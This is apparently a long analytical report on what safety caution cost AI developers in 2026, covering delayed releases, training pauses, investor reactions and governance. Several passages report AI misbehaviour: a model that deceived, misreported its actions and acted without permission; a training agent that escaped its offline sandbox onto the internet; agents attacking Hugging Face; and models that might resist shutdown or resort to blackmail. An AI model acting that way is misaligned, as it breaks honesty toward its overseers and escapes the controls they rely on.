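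- **In hacking ability, the lead was longer.** OpenAI didn't classify any of its models as Critical in cybersecurity until Astra, which it released in September, seven months after Anthropic had Mythos. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Measured against Astra, Anthropic spent four months of a seven-month lead without a general release.

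By either measure, "a significant chunk" fairly describes the time during which Anthropic could have sold the best model to everyone but didn't. The hacking comparison overstates the commercial loss because Anthropic would not have wanted to sell that ability to everyone anyway. Anthropic could also still use the model for its own research.

The February date comes from Amodei, and the model may not have been ready to sell then. Developers normally spend some weeks on final training, routine tests and setting up servers. If that work would have taken six weeks anyway, safety accounted for about two and a half of the four months. Outsiders can confirm only the period from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, to June.

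### The shutdown that followed

On 12 June, within days of that month's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access, citing national security. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that within hours Anthropic disabled commercial access to Mythos and a more restricted related model, Fable 5. Access was still off ten days later, although some American partners kept theirs.

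Amazon had prompted the order after its researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, thought the alarm was unjustified. Mowshowitz quotes her in *The Once And Future Fable #3* as saying that the researchers had asked the models to "fix this code" and then turned the answers into test scripts through several manual steps.

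The shutdown makes it harder to estimate from Anthropic's summer revenue what general release was worth. It also changes the comparison between waiting and releasing, because a developer that releases a model officials consider dangerous can lose all of its sales at once. Anthropic's four months of extra work on safeguards didn't prevent that.

### Partners, chips and marketing

Restricted release brings in some money. By late May, about 200 organisations in 15 countries had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos partners. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 25 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Terra in October. But 200 customers can't replace a mass market. To bring in $1 billion a year, they would have to spend an average of $5 million each, and that would be only about 2% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May.

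The partners were probably worth more to Anthropic for the business and publicity they could bring. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, all of which could become larger customers. Anthropic could also advertise their results. It reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by late May, and Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox while testing the model.

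Altman dismissed the restricted launch as "fear-based marketing" (Machine Herald, 2026), yet OpenAI used the same approach. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security experts a week after the Mythos announcement, according to Parameter, and followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. OpenAI may have shared Anthropic's worries about misuse or wanted the same customers. Either way, copying the restricted release so quickly suggests that OpenAI didn't see it as purely a sacrifice.

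A shortage of computing power could also have delayed Mythos. The model is larger than Anthropic's others, so it costs more to run, and a general release would have taken chips away from models that were already earning money. Augment lists signs that the company badly needed capacity, including a reported contract to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. These signs don't prove that a shortage delayed the launch, and a company short of chips would begin with a few high-paying partners, as would one worried about hackers, so the form of the release doesn't show which concern mattered more. Comparing the launch plans with records of when new capacity became available would help determine that.

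Google may also have had a commercial motive for announcing Argon with only a restricted release. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* says Argon was the company's first flagship model since February, and mentions a Bloomberg report that some people at Google feared it might not match its rivals. A developer in that position gains from announcing early, because customers who know a new model is coming have a reason not to switch. The results give this suspicion only limited support, since one independent firm reportedly rated Argon level with GPT-6 Astra.

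### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI limited what it lost by delaying Astra by selling another model to the customers who most wanted it. On 10 August, three days after slowing Astra's release, it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refused fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Selected organisations later got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers had to wait some days longer. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch frustrated users and that Altman apologised. Users complained about a wait of days, which suggests that customers notice a delay mainly when they can see others using the product.

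OpenAI kept part of the restriction after launch, limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This costs a developer much less than holding back a whole model, because most customers want help with documents and software and never ask for a working cyberattack.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer cancelling a launch because of test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain said OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that persistence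 also makes a model more likely to overstep its instructions.

OpenAI lost less by this decision than it might seem, for two reasons. First, it was cancelling an upgrade to a product only a few weeks old. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Second, it didn't waste the training, because it planned to use the same base for further reinforcement learning and later GPT-6 models, as the Azerbaijani technology site InfoCity (2026) reports in *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности*.

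OpenAI also kept releasing models. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in late October, meets the Critical threshold too and, by OpenAI's account, performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the price per token. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

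The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would mostly have hurt OpenAI's own customers. A business that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Cancelling the launch was therefore partly ordinary quality control, and it's weak evidence that OpenAI would give up sales to protect people who aren't its customers. Astra's delay in August is better evidence, because a model that hacks well would mainly harm people who had never bought it.

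### Training delays

A training delay costs a developer no sales until its next model arrives late. Both leading companies postponed training in the autumn of 2026:

| Developer | What it delayed, and for how long | Stated reason | What stayed on sale | Revenue or market position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training, testing and some internal use of its most capable models, for at most about eight weeks from 20 September | An agent in training had got onto the internet | GPT-6 Astra and the rest of its range | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
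| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, from November to January, at least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Too early to tell |

OpenAI's pause drew less attention than Anthropic's, although it may have lasted as long. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. The company then stopped work with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. Bloomberg calls the pause brief and says OpenAI had "only recently" resumed by 17 November, after cutting the models off from the internet.

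Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. In an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. Any lost revenue would appear much later. For example, if a model took five months to go from the start of training to sale, the delay would first affect sales in April 2027.

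Anthropic has also moved staff off model development, which is a loss whatever happens to the schedule. Amodei said that dozens of technical employees had already left model-building teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Because skilled researchers are scarce at the company, this could slow the next model by more than six weeks.

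Tech Trenches is more sceptical, because Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its listing document of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Buyers in the November listing could therefore have known about the delay before they paid for their shares.

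The stated reason for the wait may also be incomplete. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to set up new computing systems that protect a model's parameters from theft. But a company would also have to wait for its computers if its new data centre were running late. Only the company's construction and delivery schedules could show whether it waited because of security or did the security work while waiting for another reason.

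### The 14-day waiting rule

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a second limit on its own pace. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. They may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

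The rule slows Anthropic's research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model lets them work 10% faster, Anthropic loses 1.4 days' worth of research in a 14-day wait and nine days' worth in a 90-day wait. The loss grows with the size of the improvement. If the new model doubled the pace, a 14-day wait would set research back by 14 days. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic most in the situation it is meant to prevent.

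Enforcement is the weak point. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of which projects used the model. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. For example, research on getting a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides for itself how to classify that research.

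### Models that only their developer can use

A developer that delays releasing a model can still benefit by using it internally. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. Google said one team of Argon agents found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

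Delaying a release by itself reduces a developer's revenue but does little to slow its research. The developer may even gain an advantage over its rivals, who can't test the model or learn from it and may not know it exists.

Internal deployment also removes most of the reactions that could make a developer change course. Customers can't cancel subscriptions over a model that isn't on sale, and journalists can't try it. Public complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw a flattering GPT-4o update within days. If an internal model misleads a few thousand employees, the public may never hear of it, and those employees have a financial interest in the company's success. The developer also loses information, because millions of users find faults that a testing team misses.

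A model kept inside the company can still do harm. The agent that reached the internet on 20 September was still in training, and no customer had used it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also OpenAI's, and they were running in a test.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

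OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had limited its internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei didn't name the model or say when Anthropic made the decision, so it's unclear whether the staff debate influenced it.

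A developer that limits internal use of a model gives up some of the research benefit it would keep by only delaying release. Limits on internal use are also the hardest form of caution for outsiders to confirm. The evaluators Anthropic has brought in from METR, SecureBio and Accenture are the most likely to be able to do so, if their access is as broad as the company says. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that it is.

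## Do investors reward or penalise caution?

A developer that holds a model back can lose sales, and if investors think less of a cautious company, its shares also fall and its next fundraising becomes more expensive. Two share-price moves in late 2026 are weak evidence of how investors view caution, because they involved different companies and different news. Chipmakers' shares slumped on 14 September, after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed, while Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November, when it announced a delay of its own.

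### The sell-off of 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so Monday was investors' first chance to trade on it. Many published figures are early or intraday, including those in Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). The closing prices come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and the chip index's close comes from a Taiwanese report, NOWnews' *AI晶片股遭拋售！油價及美債殖利率雙飆、美股齊跌 費半重摔近6%*.

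| | Early or intraday | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | −5.1% | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.6% | −3.4% |
| SoftBank (in Tokyo) | −13.2% at worst | −10.7% |
| SpaceX | −1.6% | −2.0% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3% | −0.6% |

The essay probably caused much of this sell-off. Oil prices also rose that day, and the yield on ten-year government bonds touched 5%. Those pressures should hurt most companies, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and the losses were mainly among companies that supply AI data centres. All 30 members of the chip index fell, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026), a Chinese market report, and Corning, which makes optical fibre, lost 13.7%.

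Cybersecurity stocks, by contrast, rose sharply, with CrowdStrike gaining 13.9% and Palo Alto Networks 13.1%. Amodei had warned in the essay that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, which would be good for companies that sell defences. Monday's prices therefore combine reactions to the essay's news about danger and its news about pace.

SoftBank's fall is the hardest to interpret. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, and Altman had endorsed a slowdown that weekend and also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026. As Choe points out, the delay in listing postponed a large payout for OpenAI's early investors. SoftBank's shareholders therefore had reason to sell even if they expected AI development to continue at full speed.

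Nvidia's fall that day was less unusual than the headlines suggest. Under the assumptions used for DeepSeek R1, a beta of 2 and a daily standard deviation of 3%, its abnormal return was −2.4%, with a t-statistic of −0.8. Nvidia fell much further, by 9.3%, on 5 November, when there was no safety announcement. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* attributes that fall to borrowing costs and to election results that made forced pauses in data-centre construction more likely. At a beta of 2, the S&P 500's 4.4% loss the same day would account for nearly all of Nvidia's fall, although AI shares were themselves pulling the index down.

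The September losses didn't last. The chip index closed at 11,131 on 14 September, which implies a level of 11,824 before the essay. Nine days later it was trading at 12,433, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026). Investors may have decided that no slowdown was coming, especially as Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 the day before, or other good news may have lifted the shares.

### What each price can measure

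In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria explained why a slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips far more than those that buy them. Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year after running costs and spends $80 billion of it on new data centres. If it cuts that spending by a quarter, its remaining cash doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, while its suppliers lose $20 billion in sales. On the morning of 14 September, Alphabet's shares rose by almost 2%, Microsoft's by 1.6% and Meta's by about 1.4%, while chipmakers' shares fell.

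One developer's delay is a different kind of news:

| | The whole industry slows | One developer delays |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on chip suppliers | They sell less | Little, because rivals keep buying |
| Effect on the developer | It grows more slowly, but spends less and loses no ground to rivals | It may lose ground to rivals, but has more time to prevent an accident |

The chip index's fall on 14 September belongs in the top left of this table and the rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November in the bottom right, so the two don't conflict. Anthropic also could not have cut its computing purchases much during a six-week delay. Mowshowitz, in a reading of the company's listing document, quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that it owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. It can't cancel most of them, and it must pay much of the money however little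 computing it uses.

Anthropic was not publicly traded in September, so nobody can compare its shareholders' reactions to the two announcements. Alphabet and Meta are the nearest substitutes, since both develop frontier models. Their gains that morning don't show that investors like caution either. If Luria is right, shareholders welcomed the prospect of lower spending. The analyst Dan Ives also suggested that Meta and others could catch up while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, in which case investors were rewarding Meta for its rivals' caution.

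Many investors also doubted that anybody would slow down. Luria noted that no company had announced a halt to training. Reuters reported that Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine firms holding back while rivals pushed ahead. HSBC's Max Kettner called the fears "overblown" in Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). If investors thought a slowdown was only 20% likely and chip shares fell by 5%, the shares would have fallen by roughly 25% had investors been certain of a slowdown.

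Michael Burry, who bet successfully against the American housing market before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. If enough investors agreed with him, chip shares fell because a call for caution looked like a sign of weak demand. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons likewise risks looking slow to investors.

### The rise of 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 at the close on Friday 27 November to $106.45 at the close on Monday. Nolan put the jump at the opening at roughly 7%, but the German market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives an opening price of $96.71, which is 5.3% above Friday's close. By the report's figure, about two-thirds of the day's gain came after trading began. The opening price should already have reflected much of investors' first response to the delay, so other causes become more likely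 later in the day. However, investors sometimes need time to respond, as they did with DeepSeek R1.

There were other reasons for the shares to rise. MSCI was adding them to its indexes at that day's close. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen by about 11% on Friday, before Anthropic announced the delay. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that an analyst at GF Securities estimated the company's run-rate revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's automated alert lists that estimate and the index change as good news for the shares, and the delay as bad news.

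Anthropic also published four papers that day on theoretical attacks against two widely used encryption methods, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. Rumours of a breakthrough had circulated all weekend. On 3 December, after Anthropic and other technology companies had urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption, the shares rose another 9.3% to a record $122.18. CoinGape reports that analysts saw a commercial angle in the research. Investors may therefore have been rewarding Anthropic for showing what its models could do rather than for holding one back.

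The index change can't explain everything either. MSCI had confirmed it soon after the shares began trading, so traders had more than a week to buy ahead of the funds. Joining an index also doesn't always lift a share price. SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, as Reuters (2026) pointed out when Anthropic won a place in the same index.

Anthropic had also already disclosed the training delay in its listing document, as Tech Trenches pointed out. The main news for investors on 30 November was the delay's exact length, the pause in releasing some finished models and Amodei's proposals for legislation. Any reaction to the delay itself was probably already reflected in the price investors paid in the listing.

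If the delay moved all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and investors wanted a return of 12% a year, the company would be worth about 1.3% less, or $16 billion at Friday's price. Losing a lead could reduce its value by more, and avoiding an accident could be worth more than either. But an effect of 1% or 2% would be undetectable in a share that had moved by 11% the previous session. The day's trading can rule out only a penalty too large for index buying, encryption and revenue together to mask.

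Later announcements won't be much easier to judge. According to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), existing holders can sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, four days after another index provider adds the company. Nasdaq's index change follows on 21 December. If the company made a safety announcement around these dates, nobody could tell, once again, how much of the price move it caused.

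### Below the offer price

The outlook for the same shares had seemed gloomier six days before the delay. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17, and fell below the $83 listing price on 24 November. On the same day, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their strongest models too unsafe to release. Anyone who wanted to argue that investors punish recklessness could cite these two events together.

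That reading is unlikely because chip shares moved in much the same way. The chip index fell by 7.9% on 24 November, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*, while Anthropic was down 5.4% in early trading. The next day the chip index lost almost 8% before recovering to close 1.4% lower. Anthropic's shares also fell, to $73.85, and then recovered to $82.79. Investors seem to have been trading AI shares as a group, and an alarming story about two developers gives them little reason to sell shares in memory-chip makers.

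Anthropic did have problems of its own. The day before, its shares had missed a rally in which the chip index gained 14%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions cheaper open-weight models, the cost of data centres and sales by insiders. A filing made public late on 23 November showed that Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks that ran the listing. These sales were tiny relative to the company's $1.5 trillion value, but investors sometimes take such sales as a hint about what managers expect.

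Share prices often fall soon after large listings. Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month. Anthropic's shares were back above $83 within three days.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's listing had been warned at length about the risks. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly include long lists of risks. Anthropic's is still long compared with SpaceX's. The Reuters journalists Wang and Soni reviewed an earlier draft in which risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, or 31%, compared with 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, for SpaceX.

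Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the document containing these warnings plays down the danger. He writes that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions can be true, because a long list of risks can include the worst ones without discussing them at length.

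The document is less clear about what caution costs. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as uncertain, but didn't disclose how much it spends on that work. It had earlier said that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. Investors can't tell from this whether the company spends too little or too much on safety, so they have little basis for rewarding the spending.

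Anthropic warned investors that safeguards could slow its progress, but it also said it believed "the market will reward" building trustworthy systems. Both statements could be true, because customers have reason to pay for safety work that protects them and much less reason to pay for safety work that doesn't.

Mowshowitz points to a sharper conflict. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. It also presents pacing as a matter for the whole industry, except for admitting outside evaluators. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait before using a new model to build better ones. The wait is short, but shareholders who had read the document could reasonably have expected none.

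The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but raised the price to $83, and they still opened 34% higher, according to Asianet Newsable. The banks then used an option to buy more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. This shows strong demand for the company, whose third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, but not whether buyers liked its caution, ignored it or accepted it as a drawback. Axios had suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a company with a legal duty to the public, but enthusiasm for the rest of the company outweighed any such reluctance.

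Investors also have a financial reason to ignore the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. A shareholder who sells Anthropic to buy Google or a government bond is no better off in that event. A lower risk of extinction therefore adds almost nothing to the share price, however much investors may value it personally.

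After a smaller disaster, lawsuits, bans and lost customers would hurt Anthropic's shareholders more than those of other companies. Anthropic says that insurers may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the company would have to bear more of the loss itself. That should make prevention more valuable to shareholders, though only up to the value of their shares.

Bondholders may value caution more than shareholders do. They receive fixed payments however fast the company grows, so they gain less from a quick launch but still lose if an accident ruins the company. Anthropic's junior debt yields around 8.5%, by Mowshowitz's account, and a fall in that yield after a safety announcement would be stronger evidence that investors reward caution than a rise in the share price. This test is imperfect, because a delay that let rivals overtake Anthropic would also worry its lenders.

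If Anthropic disappointed investors and its share price fell, it could still pay for all its training and testing next year. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing and private placement added about $107 billion. The cloud contracts probably put more pressure on it. Spread evenly, the $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with revenue that was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. With bills that large, Anthropic needs its new models to sell whether or not its shareholders are patient.

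### Accidents and shareholder votes

If investors reward caution, they should also penalise a lack of it when something goes wrong. In the best-known case, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day in February 2023, wiping out about $100 billion of market value, after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. But Microsoft had unveiled its AI version of Bing the day before the fall, and investors were already worried that Google was losing its lead in search. A manager could have concluded either that Google needed to check its chatbot more carefully or that it needed to catch up faster.

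Most of the serious incidents since then happened at companies without listed shares. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and xAI was private when Grok undressed people in photos. The closest thing to a price reaction came in the autumn, when OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from investors by at least a tenth while states were investigating it. But investors were paying less for AI companies in general, and the chip index fell by 24% between 29 October and 25 November, so the cut is weak evidence that they were penalising OpenAI for its accidents.

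An event study of AI accidents would need dozens of incidents at listed companies and the hour each one became public. It would also have to distinguish harmful failures from embarrassing ones, which may cost shareholders more.

Shareholders can also vote on proposals about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, proposed that Apple and Netflix report on how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. The proposals won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is a lot for something management opposes. But neither company is a frontier developer, and a report on ethical guidelines costs very little, so the votes don't show that the same shareholders would accept a delayed product.

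Such a proposal can't pass without the founders' support at most frontier developers that are listed or belong to listed companies, because founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. If founders with 50.1% of the votes oppose a proposal and 80% of the other votes support it, it fails with about 40% of the vote. A proposal to speed up releases would also fail if the founders opposed it, so founder control protects management whether it is cautious or careless.

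### Can a company's structure protect a cautious decision?

Before the listing, PitchBook treated Anthropic's governance as the most uncertain item on its scorecard, partly because nobody knew whether the founders would keep control. They did. Mowshowitz sets out five kinds of shares:

| Shares | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public | Ordinary votes |
| Class N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | No votes |
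| Class F (a single share) | The founders jointly | 50.1% of ordinary votes, however many shares Anthropic issues |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, though one seat has special rules |
| Class E | Employees | Votes on special matters |

Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders over a delay, and two of the company's largest backers have no vote. But the founders still have a personal interest in a rising share price. They own about 10% of the company, so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall would reduce the value of their shares by $1.5 billion.

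The trust could in principle act as a check on them, since its trustees have no financial stake. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its influence would grow once enough founders had left.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps directors defend a decision to delay a model, but is less effective at stopping them from releasing one too early. Directors who delay can tell a court that the law required them to consider the public as well as profits. If they release too early, the public cannot sue them for neglecting that duty. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can, and those who made money from the release are unlikely to sue.

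OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that on safety and security questions the directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, which might otherwise lead them to hurry. The commitment is hard to enforce, because a director who has the share price in mind can give another reason, and nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the business.

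OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 tested how far a board's legal control goes. The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss him and no duty to maximise investors' profits. It removed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

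The board never said it was trying to stop a release, so this wasn't a case of investors overturning a safety decision. But it shows that directors can lose despite having full legal authority, if people without that authority can take the staff and the money elsewhere. A trust or foundation that tried to hold back a model against the wishes of the company's leaders could face the same threat. Employees don't always side with growth, though, as the doubts among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 showed.

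## How can anyone show that a reaction caused a decision?

To show that a reaction moved a launch, a researcher needs to know both the date the developer had planned before the reaction and the actual launch date. Suppose a developer launches a model on 20 May, a week after a rival's launch. If it had planned on 20 May all along, the rival's launch didn't affect the date. If it had planned on 3 June, it may have hurried, and if it had planned on 6 May, it may have held the model back to improve it. Outsiders usually learn only the actual launch date, so they can't tell which of these happened.

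A plan announced before a reaction can help show whether the reaction caused a decision. Altman said on 20 December 2024 that OpenAI would release o3-mini around the end of January. OpenAI launched it on 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1 and a few days after Altman had responded to R1 by promising to bring some releases forward. Given the December plan, R1 can have moved the launch by a few days at most, though someone who knew only the January dates would probably count it as a reaction.

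Developers' plans rarely become public before the reactions that might have changed them. On 8 December 2025, *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* (Wrede, 2025) cited media reports that OpenAI planned to unveil a new model, and GPT-5.2 appeared three days later. Gemini 3 had already been out for weeks when the article appeared, so the reports can't show what OpenAI had intended before Gemini 3's release.

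Even when the planned date is reliable, a change to it doesn't prove that a reaction caused the change. Launches slip because of bugs, late chips or bad test results, and a developer might have changed its plan that week regardless of what its rivals did.

### What each kind of evidence can show

For a single decision, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly like this, strongest first:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
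|---|---|---|
| Internal documents from before and after the reaction | That a launch date or testing plan changed, and when | Rarely public, and lawyers choose which passages to quote |
| Staff testimony, especially under oath | What people heard at the time and what they think the reason was | Faulty memory, grievances and partial knowledge |
| A company's public statements | The reason the company is willing to give | The company can pick a flattering reason |
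| Written policies | What a rival's behaviour would allow the company to do | Doesn't show that the company ever did it |
| Launch dates | Whether launches follow one another more often than chance predicts | Almost useless for any one launch |

A public statement deserves more weight when it embarrasses the company that makes it. OpenAI's admission that it was wrong to put user ratings ahead of its testers' doubts in April 2025 is therefore good evidence. Simo's denial that the code red set GPT-5.2's launch date is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

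Launch dates rank last only because the question here is what caused a single decision. If the question were whether developers in general speed up after a rival's launch, a large enough set of dates could be better evidence than any number of anecdotes.

### What the courts have brought out

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents and make its executives answer under oath, so they are the most likely source of the missing dates. So far, the public exhibits and testimony have revealed more about how OpenAI's leaders behaved than about why the company released a model on a given day.

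*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes a deposition in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the case in which Musk accused the company of betraying its nonprofit origins. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is sworn evidence that someone tried to get a model past a safety check, but it doesn't show whether a competitor was the reason. Murati also has a competing interest, since she now runs a rival company.

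Musk's lawyer also used old journals kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Notes written at the time are the right kind of evidence, but the passages quoted in Khaleej Times' *Potential spy, Altman striking back* (2026) are about money and control of the company. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that verdict was about OpenAI's change of structure and doesn't show what determined its launch dates.

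The lawsuits over GPT-4o directly address the timing of its launch. Families of ChatGPT users who died have sued OpenAI, and Florida sued it on 1 June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google's and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Complaints from November 2025 allege that Altman ordered a launch on 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present Gemini on 14 May, as IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) recounts.

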